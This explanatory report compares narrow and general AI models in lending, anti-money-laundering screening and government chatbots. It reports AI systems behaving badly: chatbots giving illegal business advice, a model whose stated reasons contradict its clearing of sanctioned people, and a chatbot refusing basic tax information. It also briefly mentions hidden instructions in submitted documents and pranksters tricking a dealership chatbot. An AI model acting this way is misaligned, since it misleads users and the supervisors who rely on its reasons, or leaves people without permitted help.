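Under the CFPB's comments on the regulation, the reasons a lender gives for denying credit must accurately describe the factors it considered or scored, and the lender can't omit a principal one. It must name a factor such as "age of automobile" even if the applicant wouldn't see how it relates to repaying a loan. The CFPB considers more than four reasons unlikely to help the applicant. Another law requires a list of the factors that lowered someone's general credit score, but that list does not satisfy the duty to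 give reasons for the denial.

The standard is particularly hard for general models to meet, because a false reason for a refusal may sound more sensible than the true one. A language model might also write that an application was incomplete, since refusal letters often say so. But the lender can't use that reason if it had enough information to decide.

It is unclear which of the CFPB's comments would apply to a general model. Regulation B treats any method other than a statistically sound scoring system as "judgmental", which would probably include a general model that nobody has fitted to repayment data. For judgmental systems, the reasons given for a denial must relate to the factors reviewed by "the person making the decision". No such person exists if the model decides alone, and a loan officer who signs whatever the model recommends may not know which factors it used.

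The rules for combined systems are clearer and would suit a hybrid well. If an applicant fails the scoring stage, the lender must draw its reasons from the score. If she passes it but fails a judgmental review, the reasons must come from the review. If her score falls in a grey area and the lender refuses her after a review, the reasons must come from both. A bank that uses a general model only for borderline cases would therefore still need the model to give reasons that reflect how it actually reached its decision in those cases.

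The government withdrew some guidance on this duty but not the duty itself. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), which the bureau withdrew in May 2025, explained that lenders could not use a complex algorithm if it prevented them from giving specific and accurate reasons. The CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that ticking a reason on the bureau's sample form is enough only if the reason is specific and was a principal reason for the decision. Both circulars interpreted the regulation, and the comments on accuracy do not depend on them. In August 2026, the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, told Democrats on a House committee that the underlying law already covers decisions made with AI (NCLC 2026).

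The bureau changed Regulation B in other ways in April 2026. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) ended liability under the act for disparate impact, where a neutral policy disadvantages a protected group without good justification. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the changes took effect on July 21.

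Suppose a model approves 70% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants without using race, and a different set of features would predict defaults equally well with a smaller gap. A refused applicant could have challenged the lender over that gap under the old rule, but under the new one she would have to show that the lender treated people differently on purpose. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* points out that choosing a neutral feature as a stand-in for race still counts as intentional discrimination. Disparate-impact claims remain possible under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and under some state laws.

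Fair-housing groups and two firms, BLDS and SolasAI, sued to overturn the rule (National Fair Housing Alliance, *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, 2026). If the rule stands, lenders will have less legal reason to look for unequal effects in either kind of model. Refusal notices won't make up for this, because each explains a single decision, and an accurate reason can still be based on a feature that disadvantages a whole group.

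### Guidance for banks that leaves out generative AI

The EU's AI Act classes credit scoring as high-risk, but US bank regulators rely mostly on general guidance about models. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced the 2011 version of that guidance. The new version is SR 26-2, or OCC Bulletin 2026-13. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), it also replaces a 1997 document on examining credit-scoring models.

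The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* covers traditional statistical models and AI, except for generative AI and agentic AI (which carries out tasks with some independence), because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore applies to scorecards and boosted trees.

For the models it covers, the guidance recommends that a bank check whether the design makes sense, compare predictions with what happened, and keep monitoring the model as customers and markets change. Independent experts should be able to challenge the developers and get changes made. The depth of the checks should depend on how complex the model is, how much business relies on it and what it is for. A bank that buys its model should do these checks too, even if the supplier keeps parts of the model secret.

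The guidance isn't binding, and a bank won't face supervisory criticism merely for ignoring it, but regulators can still act if poor management of a model breaks the law or makes the bank unsafe. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) gives the old threshold as $1 billion and notes that the new text puts less emphasis on separating the people who validate a model from those who build it.

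The exclusion could lead banks to choose either kind of model. A bank with a scorecard has a recognised way to validate it, while a bank with a general model has to design its own tests and persuade examiners they are adequate. A cautious bank might therefore prefer the scorecard. But a bank that mainly wants less paperwork might choose the general model because of the lack of guidance.

That second bank would be taking a risk. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, argues that examiners will still ask how a bank tests and challenges its generative AI. Regulation B also applies to both kinds of model. Since the guidance is optional even for scorecards, excluding general models gives neither side much of a legal advantage.

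The recommended checks suit scorecards better than general models. Comparing predictions with outcomes takes a year or more, since borrowers rarely default straight away. A scorecard can stay unchanged for that long, but the supplier of a general model may have replaced it by then. Testing the replacement on old applications is quicker but less reliable, because its training data may include news about what happened to the economy after those people applied. The bank can avoid unexpected updates by running the model on its own computers, but the training data could still distort tests on old loans.

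The OCC partly filled the gap on November 4, when it announced a framework for its examiners in *Super Intelligence* (2026), whose title is the US administration's new term for AI in general. The framework covers credit decisions and applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, according to a footnote in the published text (OCC, 2026). Examiners can classify a system by the consequences of failure, the amount of human oversight and how much authority the bank has given it, rather than by its technical sophistication. A scorecard and a general model that both refuse mortgages automatically could therefore receive similar scrutiny.

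The framework still gives some weight to the kind of model. Its factors include how explainable a system is and where it came from, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). A scorecard should do better on both than a general model. The framework also notes that opaque systems can make outcomes harder to explain. However, it creates no enforceable standards and leaves banks' legal duties unchanged.

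Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, considers this too weak. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports the group's complaint that the framework does not address models that reject creditworthy people without a clear reason. The group wants a guaranteed explanation for every refusal made with AI and independent audits of lending models. Regulation B already requires the explanation, but an audit could check whether it is true, which an applicant cannot do.

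In September 2026, the umbrella group for state bank regulators also published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners can use when inspecting a bank's AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, so state examiners may question many smaller lenders about their general models even though the federal guidance is aimed at large banks.

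In April, the three federal agencies also promised to ask the public "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. According to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), an OCC report that spring had noted that banks might extend such systems to material financial decisions, and listed poor explainability and unsettled validation methods among the difficulties. The request was still only planned in June, when The Daily Record (2026) reported on regulators' growing scrutiny of AI in banks, and there was no sign of it by early December. It will only collect comments, and any new guidance would come later.

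## Finding financial crime in payments and documents

Banks have to watch all their accounts for fraud and money laundering (disguising the proceeds of crime). Software scores payments and customers and raises alerts about suspicious ones. Staff then read the customer's file, compare names with sanctions lists and decide whether to send the authorities a suspicious activity report. They also have to keep up with the regulations. Banks have long used fixed rules and narrow models for the scoring, and are now trying general models for the reading.

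### Why narrow models score the payments

HSBC's *Harnessing the power of AI to fight financial crime* reports that the bank checks about 980 million transactions a month. That is about 370 a second. If a general model took one second to check each one, the bank would need about 370 copies running day and night. A card payment also has to clear while the customer waits at the till.

In *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, Federal Reserve researchers Allen and Hatfield (2025) compared language models with simple algorithms that score how alike two names or addresses are. The language models raised 92% fewer false alarms than the best algorithm and caught 11% more true matches, but they were more than 10,000 times slower. Using the algorithms for easy cases and sending only uncertain ones to a language model cut the running time by 45% with no loss of accuracy. The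 test used 2,756 pairs of company names and addresses, half of them variations written by GPT-4o, so the accuracy figures may not hold for live payments.

Crime is also very rare among payments. Suppose one transaction in 100,000 is laundering. A model with perfect sensitivity and 99.9% specificity would find all 9,800 cases in HSBC's monthly total, but it would also raise about 980,000 false alarms. A bank therefore needs a finely graded score, so it can set the threshold to match the number of alerts its staff can handle. The score also has to be stable, or the same threshold will produce a different workload next week. A narrow model normally meets both conditions.

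### What HSBC measured

HSBC used to rely on rules with fixed limits. Finextra's *Google Cloud launches AI-powered AML tech* reports that over 95% of the alerts such systems generate are found to be false positives at the first review. In the second half of 2021, HSBC's UK bank began using a machine-learning system it had developed with Google. According to *HSBC*, Katkov's (2023) case study for the research firm Celent, the system reviews 24 months of UK records once a month, covering 8 billion transactions in 63 million accounts, and scores customers for risk. It learns from past cases and investigators' findings. The analysis takes a few days, down from about a month with the old system.

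May (2023), in *Fighting money launderers with artificial intelligence at HSBC*, reports that the bank's AI system raised 60% fewer alerts than its old rules and found two to four times as much suspicious activity. If the old rules raised 100 alerts, of which 5 were genuine, the new system would raise 40, of which 10 to 20 were genuine. The share of genuine alerts would rise from 5% to between 25% and 50%.

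HSBC produced these figures. May was a senior HSBC executive, and Google Cloud's product page, *Anti Money Laundering AI*, labels them "As measured by HSBC". The bank compared the 12 months after the system went live with the 12 months before, adjusting for seasonal patterns and leaving out the first month. In the UK, the earlier period fell during the pandemic, when spending and fraud were unusual, so some of the change may have had other causes. HSBC also requires the system to beat the old one in operational tests before it goes live in each country, which is a better safeguard than the published comparison. Neither the comparison nor the tests can count laundering that both the old and new systems miss.

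### A language model that explains the alert

*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account of a similar system at the Singaporean bank OCBC. The system looks for money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to pass on stolen money. A boosted-tree model scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week using 280 features, such as how fast money leaves the account after arriving. Analysts can investigate only about 100 of those cases. The share of alerts they confirmed rose from 61% under the old rules to 89% with the model, while alerts rose from 211 to 302 a month. That works out at about 269 confirmed mules a month instead of 129, and 33 false alarms instead of 82.

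Some features reflect earlier suspicion, as the inputs to Epic's sepsis model did. They include the number of police orders the bank has received about the customer and links to customers it has already reported. Some confirmed alerts may therefore concern people investigators would have found anyway, although the bank reports a 60% gain in detection beyond its existing reviews.

OCBC uses a hybrid system. After the trees produce a score, software calculates Shapley values and passes the ten most influential features to a language model, which turns them into a short explanation for the analyst. The model is prompted to mention nothing else. An error in the explanation cannot raise an alert, but it can lead an analyst to dismiss a real mule. Many of the 280 features measure the same thing over different periods, and this overlap can also distort the list, as it can with the reasons for refusing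 credit.

### How criminals learn the thresholds

Unlike hospital patients monitored for sepsis, money launderers change their behaviour to avoid triggering alerts. Suppose a bank's rule flags any account that pays more than five new people in a week. A gang with several mule accounts can pay four new people from one account, five from another and six from a third, then see which account the bank freezes. After that, it pays five new people a week from each account and never triggers the rule. Lowering the limit to four catches the gang for a while but flags many more honest customers.

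A model that combines hundreds of features is harder for criminals to work out, because no single limit decides the outcome. But a gang can still imitate ordinary customers. OCBC's model compares the last 7 days of activity with the last 180, so a patient criminal could increase payments gradually over months. Having to do this makes each mule account slower and more expensive to use, which still helps the bank.

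Moving to a general model might not solve the problem. Criminals cannot buy OCBC's model, but if a bank relied on a publicly available language model, they could rehearse their cover stories on it. They would not know the bank's prompt, but they could find out which kinds of story the model tends not to flag.

Adaptation is a form of dataset shift, and the usual check for shift can easily miss it. Many banks calculate a population stability index, which compares the share of customers in each score band now (*a*) with the share when the bank built the model (*e*):

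$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (a_i - e_i)\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}$$

By a common rule of thumb, an index value below 0.1 means little has changed. Suppose 90% of customers used to score low, 9% medium and 1% high, and the shares are now 92%, 7.5% and 0.5%. Half of the high scores have disappeared, but the index is only 0.007 because criminals are too small a share of customers to move it much.

Banks therefore need checks aimed at the criminals themselves:

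- **Bunching.** An unusual number of accounts just under a limit, such as exactly five new payees a week, suggests that someone has learned it.
- **Cases found another way.** If the model had already flagged 60 of the last 100 accounts that police ordered the bank to freeze, but only 40 of the next 100, it is probably losing its grip.
- **Later weeks.** Zhang and colleagues trained their model on data ending eight weeks before each test period and tested it on four separate weeks in December 2025. A steady decline over such weeks would show how soon the model needs retraining.

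Reviewers will find more missed cases by sampling customers who scored just below the alert threshold than by sampling all unflagged customers at random. If one in 10,000 unflagged customers is a money mule, a random sample of 1,000 will most likely include none.

Both banks feed new cases back into their models. OCBC's labels come from police seizure orders as well as its analysts' decisions. The police orders matter because analysts mostly see customers the system has already flagged. A model retrained only on their decisions would get better at detecting the schemes it already catches but learn little about the ones it misses.

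### Three steps and their errors

The regulations that compliance staff have to read come from more than 1,300 bodies, which issue over 60,000 updates a year by industry estimates. Ashton-Lelliott and Wardrop (2025), in *Transforming AI from Generalist Tools to Specialised Teammates*, tested whether a specialist model could help. Their white paper comes from the Regulatory Genome Project at Cambridge Judge Business School. It describes a pipeline with three steps:

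1. **Identify.** A classifier decides whether a page concerns a relevant topic, such as customer checks.
2. **Extract.** A general model picks out the sentence that contains the obligation.
3. **Classify.** A classifier matches that sentence to one of 164 specific obligations.

If each step succeeds independently of the others, the chance that a document comes through correctly is the product of the three success rates:

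$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3$$

If each step is 95% reliable, a chain of three is 86% reliable. At 85% per step, the chain is only 61% reliable, so a ten-point difference at each step grows to about 25 points by the end. Ten steps at 95% would be only 60% reliable, so a long chain needs very reliable steps whichever kind of model it uses.

The specialist is Mistral 3 Instruct, an open-weight language model with 24 billion parameters, which the company RegGenome trained further on pages labelled by experts. It began as a general model but now works as a narrow one, with one task and a fixed list of outputs. Ashton-Lelliott and Wardrop compared it with six general models available by mid-2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Grok-4. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the six. The scores are F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's labels that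 are correct with the share of the correct labels it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

| Test on 713 pages of money-laundering rules | Specialist | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| F1 for 19 broad topics | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| F1 for 164 obligations | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Documents correct after all three steps, per 100 | about 46 | about 28 |
| Cost of one run | $0.20 | $16.00 |
| Estimated human review time | 18–21 hours | 24–27 hours |

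The pipeline with the specialist processed 18 more of every 100 documents correctly, a relative gain of 64%. For cryptocurrency rules, where the best general model was Grok-4, the gain was 112%. But the pipeline with the specialist still got more than half of the documents wrong, so staff would have to check them all. RegGenome's annotators estimated the review times, and they estimated that the same work would take 30 to 36 hours without AI.

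The 64% gain is calculated from the two classification tests, not measured on a working pipeline. Nobody measured the extraction step, and the calculation seems to treat it as nearly perfect, since multiplying the F1 scores gives almost the same totals (46 and 29). An F1 score is also not the probability that a document is classified correctly. The two tests overlap too, because the models chose only the specific obligations and the researchers inferred the broad topics from those. A model that misclassifies a page at the first step will often misclassify it at the third, and multiplying the scores counts that failure twice. If the failures overlapped completely, the gain would be closer to 38%, the difference on the 164 obligations alone.

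The comparison also favoured the specialist because it had learned from labelled pages how RegGenome's analysts apply these categories, while the general models received only definitions and instructions. A version that RegGenome trained on its other sets of categories scored 0.38 on this set, below Gemini 2.5 Pro. The specialist's advantage therefore came from labelled examples of the exact task, as it did with hospital records.

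RegGenome has a commercial interest in the result. Ashton-Lelliott works there, and Wardrop founded the Regulatory Genome Project, in which the company is the private partner. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *specialised AI models’ big advantage in precision tasks* (2025), nearly 100 regulators and commercial customers use RegGenome's data. The general models tested are more than a year old, so a bank should repeat the test with current ones before relying on the size of the gap.

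The white paper's findings on stability may last longer. The researchers ran each model five times on identical inputs, with randomness set as low as the suppliers allowed. GPT-5's F1 score for a given obligation changed by an average of 6 percentage points between runs, while the specialist's scores barely changed. But most of the unspecialised open models were just as stable on the researchers' own hardware, so the stability came mainly from controlling the software, not specialist training. A bank could get much the same benefit by hosting a general model itself.

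### Language models that clear sanctions alerts

When a customer's name resembles one on a sanctions list, a junior analyst compares the two records. Under a typical policy, the analyst may clear the customer only if the birth dates conflict or the names are plainly different, and otherwise passes the case to an investigator. In *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, Huyut (2026) tested three open-weight models on this task in November. Huyut, who works for a Turkish bank, built 12,200 synthetic customers from the UK and EU lists, including listed people with respelt names or slightly wrong birth dates. Huyut compared the models with a fixed rule that cleared a customer only when the birth dates conflicted.

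| Reviewer | Listed people wrongly cleared, out of 1,097 | Innocent customers passed to an investigator, per 1,000 screened |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed date rule | 0 | 24.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 16.9 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 24 | 7.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17 | 0.6 |

Gemma nearly eliminated the investigators' unnecessary work but wrongly cleared about 1.5% of the people it reviewed who were on the sanctions list. A bank approached by 20 such people a year would wrongly accept about one every three years, breaching sanctions each time. The study did not measure how many listed people tired investigators would miss while reviewing the rule's far more numerous false alarms.

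Huyut's original analysis found the models no worse than the rule, within a margin of two percentage points set in advance. Huyut then noticed that the rule had missed 1.8% of listed people, when it should have missed none. A programming error had given 21 of them birth dates that really did conflict with the list. With those 21 removed, the rule missed nobody and all three models failed the test. Checking a simple rule against its known right answer exposed a fault in the benchmark that the language models' results had hidden.

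Each model failed in a different way. DeepSeek treated small date discrepancies as conflicts, although the policy told it not to. Gemma mostly mistook respelt or reordered names for different names. In 17 of its 24 misses, Qwen correctly described the name and date as compatible but still cleared the customer, so a supervisor who read only the reasons would have missed the error.

Huyut suggests a hybrid system in which a rule compares the dates and the model judges only the names. Software could also reject any decision that contradicts the model's own assessment. If the models had judged the names the same way, these two controls would have prevented 18 of DeepSeek's misses and 23 of Qwen's, but only 6 of Gemma's 17. Nobody has tested the combination yet. Huyut ran the models with reasoning turned off, and larger models might do better.

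The narrow software that raises the alerts had a bigger weakness. It failed to match 31% of listed people whose Arabic names appeared in Turkish spelling, such as Abdurrahman for Abd al-Rahman. Analysts and models review only customers who raise an alert, so they never see these people. Adding a neural network that compares names more flexibly reduced the failure rate only to 26%. Allen and Hatfield found better results for language models, but their study left out people's names to avoid this problem, so it doesn't show whether language models would fix it.

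### Reviewing laundering alerts and writing reports

Assessing a suspicious payment takes more judgement than matching a name. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) describes a system that gives a language model the relevant transactions, customer records and policies, and requires it to cite evidence when it recommends dismissing, monitoring or escalating an alert. The system then changes a key fact, such as a link to a risky account, to check whether the recommendation and its reasons change sensibly. On synthetic data, it did better overall than rules, conventional machine learning and a language model without these controls.

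The system's reasons were less reliable than its citations. It scored 0.98 for valid citations, but 0.88 for whether the evidence supported its claims and 0.76 for responding coherently to changed facts. An investigator who checks only that each cited record exists would miss many of the errors.

These studies do not show how often a language model agrees with experienced investigators on real alerts. Huyut took the right answers from a written policy, and OCBC's analysts gave only qualitative feedback, saying that the explanations made alerts easier to review. A bank could measure agreement by running a model on new alerts without showing investigators its recommendations, then comparing those recommendations with the investigators' decisions. A second investigator should judge the disagreements, since the first may have been wrong. The test should also include text written to influence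 the model, because criminals can hide instructions in the documents they submit.

Banks also want language models to draft suspicious activity reports. *Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues, 2025) names invented facts and poor matching of evidence to types of crime as the main risks, and describes a system in which investigators revise every draft. An invented payment could lead the police to investigate an innocent person, who usually cannot correct the error because the law generally forbids banks to reveal that they have filed a report. Software can check each amount, date and account number in a draft against the bank's records, but only an investigator can judge whether the payments amount to laundering or notice that the draft leaves out an innocent explanation.

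HSBC is extending its work with Google to general models through a partnership, announced in June 2026, that includes Gemini models and AI agents and covers financial crime among other areas (HSBC, 2026). From July 2027, EU rules will require "meaningful human intervention" in automated decisions to accept, refuse or keep a customer. Huyut points out that a model that clears alerts reduces human involvement in the decisions where a listed person can be missed. Investigators already see the cases a model escalates, so a bank should draw its review sample from those the model clears.

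## Telling the public what the rules are

A bank investigator can check a model's decision against a written policy, but a café owner who asks a city chatbot whether she may refuse cash usually doesn't know the rule. A wrong answer could lead her to break the law. Governments still want chatbots for such questions because their websites are large and their phone lines are busy. GOV.UK, the British government's website, has more than 80,000 pages of guidance, and some government call centres take around 100,000 calls a day, according to the press release *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support* (2026).

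### MyCity's wrong answers

New York City put its MyCity chatbot online in autumn 2023 to help business owners follow city rules. It ran on Microsoft's AI service, and the city promised "trusted information" from more than 2,000 official web pages. In March 2024, reporters at The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, tested it. The Markup's *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law* (2026), a reprint of their article, includes these answers:

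| Question | Chatbot's answer | Actual rule |
|---|---|---|
| Must landlords accept tenants with housing vouchers? | No | Yes, except in some small buildings where the landlord or their family lives |
| Can a restaurant refuse cash? | Yes | No, under a 2020 city law |
| Can a business take its workers' tips? | Yes | No, though tips sometimes count towards the minimum wage |
| Can a landlord lock out a tenant? | Yes | Not once the tenant has lived there for 30 days |
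| Is there a limit on rents? | No | Yes, for the city's many rent-stabilised homes |

The answers also varied. The chatbot once gave a reporter the right answer about vouchers, but ten colleagues who asked the same question all got the wrong one. The chatbot's page suggested checking answers against its links, but many answers had no links.

A city spokesperson replied that the chatbot was a pilot, had already given thousands of people accurate answers and would improve. Mayor Eric Adams admitted it was "wrong in some areas" but kept it online, as the Brooklyn Eagle's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024) reports.

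The city also changed the warning on the page, which had been a small note that the chatbot might occasionally produce "incorrect, harmful or biased content". In the new warning, the city called the chatbot a beta product and told visitors to double-check its answers and not to use them as legal or professional advice. According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024), reporters then asked the chatbot whether they could use it for professional business advice, and it answered yes. The warning was also hard to follow because the city had built the chatbot to answer questions about the law.

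### The audit and the end of MyCity's chatbot

In March 2025 the city extended the chatbot to general city services. The city's auditors tested it that year and still got inconsistent answers, according to the NYC Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025). When they asked about business waste, the chatbot first replied that it only covered city government topics, then gave a detailed answer when they asked again. It gave no useful answer about summer camps for a "kid 5 year old", but did when the auditors wrote "5 year old kid". The auditors worried that this would particularly affect people with learning disabilities and those who speak English as a second language.

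The auditors and the city's technology office disagreed about how well the chatbot worked. In July and August 2025, users asked more than 2,200 questions, and 70 users rated an answer, 50 of them negatively. The auditors reported this as 71% negative feedback. The office reported about 2.25%, which is roughly those 50 ratings divided by the total number of questions. Neither percentage measures accuracy, because people with a complaint may be more likely to leave a rating, and someone who receives a convincing wrong answer has no reason to complain.

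The office also claimed over 95% accuracy, but it calculated that figure using the number of prompts its system recorded as the denominator, not the number of questions people asked. When the auditors used the number of questions, they got between 84.8% and 92.7% for August.

Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" in January 2026 and said that cutting it could save money. The city had taken it down by February 4. Mamdani put its cost at around half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) gives a reported figure of nearly $600,000 for building its foundations alone, but the cost of running it is unknown. AI Now Institute (2024) had already pointed out that the city's master agreement with Microsoft was not public. The wider MyCity programme, which includes a childcare portal and other services, cost more than $100 million.

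### How GOV.UK Chat finds its answers

The UK's Government Digital Service (GDS) was testing a similar chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, when New York launched its own. GOV.UK Chat uses retrieval-augmented generation, like the medical products described earlier. GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes the process.

Before anyone asks a question, software filters out pages that contain personal information and splits the rest into passages at their headings. An embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so passages about similar things get similar lists. The software does the same with the user's question and looks for the passages with the closest lists. It can match "heating payment" to a page about the Winter Fuel Payment even though the wording differs. The software then ranks the results again to favour current and relevant types of document.

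A language model, currently one of Anthropic's Claude models, then writes an answer from those passages and cites them. If the passages cover only part of the question, the model should give a partial answer. One set of checks blocks inappropriate questions before the model answers, and another screens the answer before the user sees it.

Retrieval can fail here in the same ways as in the medical products, and the guidance may be incomplete. MyCity made errors even though it drew on official pages, so a buyer shouldn't treat the use of official sources as proof of accuracy.

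### Two years of pilots before release

The Government Digital Service (GDS) tried the chatbot on colleagues, then on a dozen users, then invited 1,000 people to a private pilot. In a survey of 157 users, nearly 70% found the answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied. But GDS's report, *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024), concluded that the answers were not accurate enough for a site like GOV.UK. The chatbot also hallucinated a few times, mostly when questions were ambiguous or inappropriate. Some users dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK brand.

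GDS therefore kept testing instead of releasing it. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports on two more pilots, in which 10,136 people used a web version and 641 used one in the GOV.UK phone app. Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%. In the app survey, 73% found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied. Only 45 people answered that survey, so the true share who found it useful could plausibly be from about 60% to 86%. Although the answers had become more accurate, the results give little evidence that users were more satisfied than in 2023. Slow responses, which averaged 10.7 seconds, may partly explain this.

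The chatbot answered 88% of the questions within its scope. If 90% of those answers were accurate, about 79 of every 100 such questions got an accurate answer, 9 got an inaccurate or incomplete one, and 12 got no answer.

GOV.UK Chat's 90% and the New York auditors' similar figures for MyCity measure different things. GDS counts an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards for published GOV.UK content, so an answer that leaves something out can fail. New York's figures came from the technology office's own classification of answers. None of these figures shows how many errors would lead someone to break a rule or lose money.

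The Government Digital Service (GDS) released GOV.UK Chat in the GOV.UK app without publicity on March 26, 2026. More than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions in the next seven weeks, before GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) announced the official launch on May 14. In August, GDS's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) still called the chatbot experimental. GDS had planned to start testing ways to offer it on the website later in the year.

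### Independent tests after the launch

The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group tested the GOV.UK chatbot on common tax questions in May. *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports that the chatbot gave a good answer about whether £5,000 of bank interest requires a tax return. But when the testers asked about giving a house to a sister, it answered that no capital gains tax would arise. In fact, the tax system generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver may owe tax.

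The testers also asked whether someone with a pension of £33,000 had to repay their heating payment, and the chatbot said no. But the £35,000 limit applies to total taxable income, so someone who also earned £3,000 in rent would have to repay it. The chatbot then suggested checking the limit, but a reader could easily stop at the first line.

A writer for the consumer group Which? had the opposite problem. The writer asked a chatbot several times how to reduce inheritance tax, and it refused each time because it does not give advice. On the third attempt, it showed a message that its answer had not met the content guidelines. The check may have stopped a misleading answer, but it left the writer without basic information.

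People who follow a wrong answer still have to pay the tax they owe and may face a penalty. Which? explains that the tax authority may be bound by its own wrong advice only if relying on it was reasonable, among other conditions. The chatbot repeatedly warns users to check the guidance, which makes it hard to argue that relying on its answer alone was reasonable. The warnings help protect the government from the cost of errors, but users have to open the links to benefit from them.

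### A chatbot with fixed answers

A narrow model can answer questions without writing any text. Staff first write a set of approved answers, perhaps 300, and label several thousand past questions with the answer each one needed. A classifier trained on these examples gives each new question a score *s* for every approved answer and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

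The software shows the most likely answer if its probability is above a threshold. Otherwise it declines and gives the user a phone number or a link.

This design cannot invent a rule. A lawyer can read all 300 answers before launch, and when the law changes, staff can find and correct the affected ones. The system can still show the wrong answer or one that is out of date.

The probabilities can also be misleading, because they always add up to 100%. Suppose there are three approved answers. A fairly clear question scores 2, 0.5 and 0.1, so the best match gets 73%. An unrelated question scores −3, −5 and −5, which are all very low, but the best match still gets 79%. Developers can reduce this problem by also requiring a minimum score, or by training the classifier on unrelated questions labeled "none of these".

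Three invented questions to a city business service show how the two designs differ. The fixed-answer system has a threshold of 80%.

| Question | Fixed answers | General model with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| "Can my café refuse cash?" | Matches the answer on cash at 96% and shows it | Usually finds the rule and answers no, but could answer yes, as MyCity did |
| "Another baker uses my kitchen at night. Does my permit cover her?" | Best match is "Renewing a food permit" at 41%, so it declines | May combine two pages into a useful answer, or wrongly stretch a rule about one business to cover two |
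| "Can I keep the tips?" | "Rules for owners" gets 48% and "Rules for workers" 45%, so it declines or offers both | May ask who is asking, or guess |

The fixed-answer system is the better choice for the common question because everyone who asks it in the same words gets the same approved text. The general model is more useful for the unusual question if official pages cover it. If they don't, the general model's answer may sound just as confident, while the fixed-answer system makes clear that the baker needs to ask someone.

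Either design can handle the ambiguous question. A worker can generally keep tips, while an owner can't take them from staff, so guessing which one the user is could produce a badly wrong answer. The fixed-answer system can show both titles and let the user choose, though someone has to program this. GDS added clarifying questions to GOV.UK Chat after its web pilot, but the heating-payment answer shows that the chatbot doesn't always use them when it should.

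### When the chatbot declines

Declining to answer avoids a wrong answer but doesn't solve the user's problem. The baker may phone the city and wait on hold, give up and guess, or ask an ordinary chatbot. The Open Data Institute tested general models on questions about UK public services and found them mostly accurate, but some answers were significantly wrong. In one example from Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, a model misstated who could claim an allowance for raising a child whose parents had died.

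Suppose 1,000 people ask a question. A fixed-answer system answers 600 and gets 1% wrong, making 6 errors. A general model answers 900 and gets 4% wrong, making 36. The narrow system makes 30 fewer errors but turns away 300 more people. If more than 30 of those 300 then guess and get the rule wrong, the narrow system leaves more people misinformed. A city could estimate how many guess wrong by phoning a sample of the people it turned away. The result would depend heavily on whether a person was available to help them. Singapore's government began testing a chatbot for official information in August 2026 and describes it as no replacement for helplines or officers, according to CNA's *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible* (2026).

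A rule New York City proposed in October 2026 for companies' chatbots would require businesses to let customers talk to a person and to stop repeatedly sending them to menus that don't answer their questions, according to *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (Sundaram, 2026). A fixed-answer system that kept offering the baker its page on permit renewals could break such a rule. But MyCity's general model also refused to answer questions it should have answered, so using a general model doesn't remove the need for a human.

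A hybrid system can avoid some refusals. A general model reads the question and picks an approved answer, and the user sees only the approved text. GOV.UK Chat does something similar at an earlier step, when its language model chooses from a fixed set of response types, such as replying to a greeting or handling a request for advice. City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) describes how New York's 311 app uses AI to match a resident's photo to the right type of service request. A hybrid with a fixed list of answers would probably handle unusual wording better than a small classifier, but it couldn't help the baker if nobody had written an answer for her.

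### Comparing the misuse surfaces

A public chatbot has to accept messages from anyone, including people who want to embarrass the government. Someone may try to get a general model to produce offensive text, discuss unrelated subjects or make a promise its owner never intended. The Markup's investigation mentions pranksters who tricked a car dealership's chatbot into agreeing to sell vehicles for a dollar.

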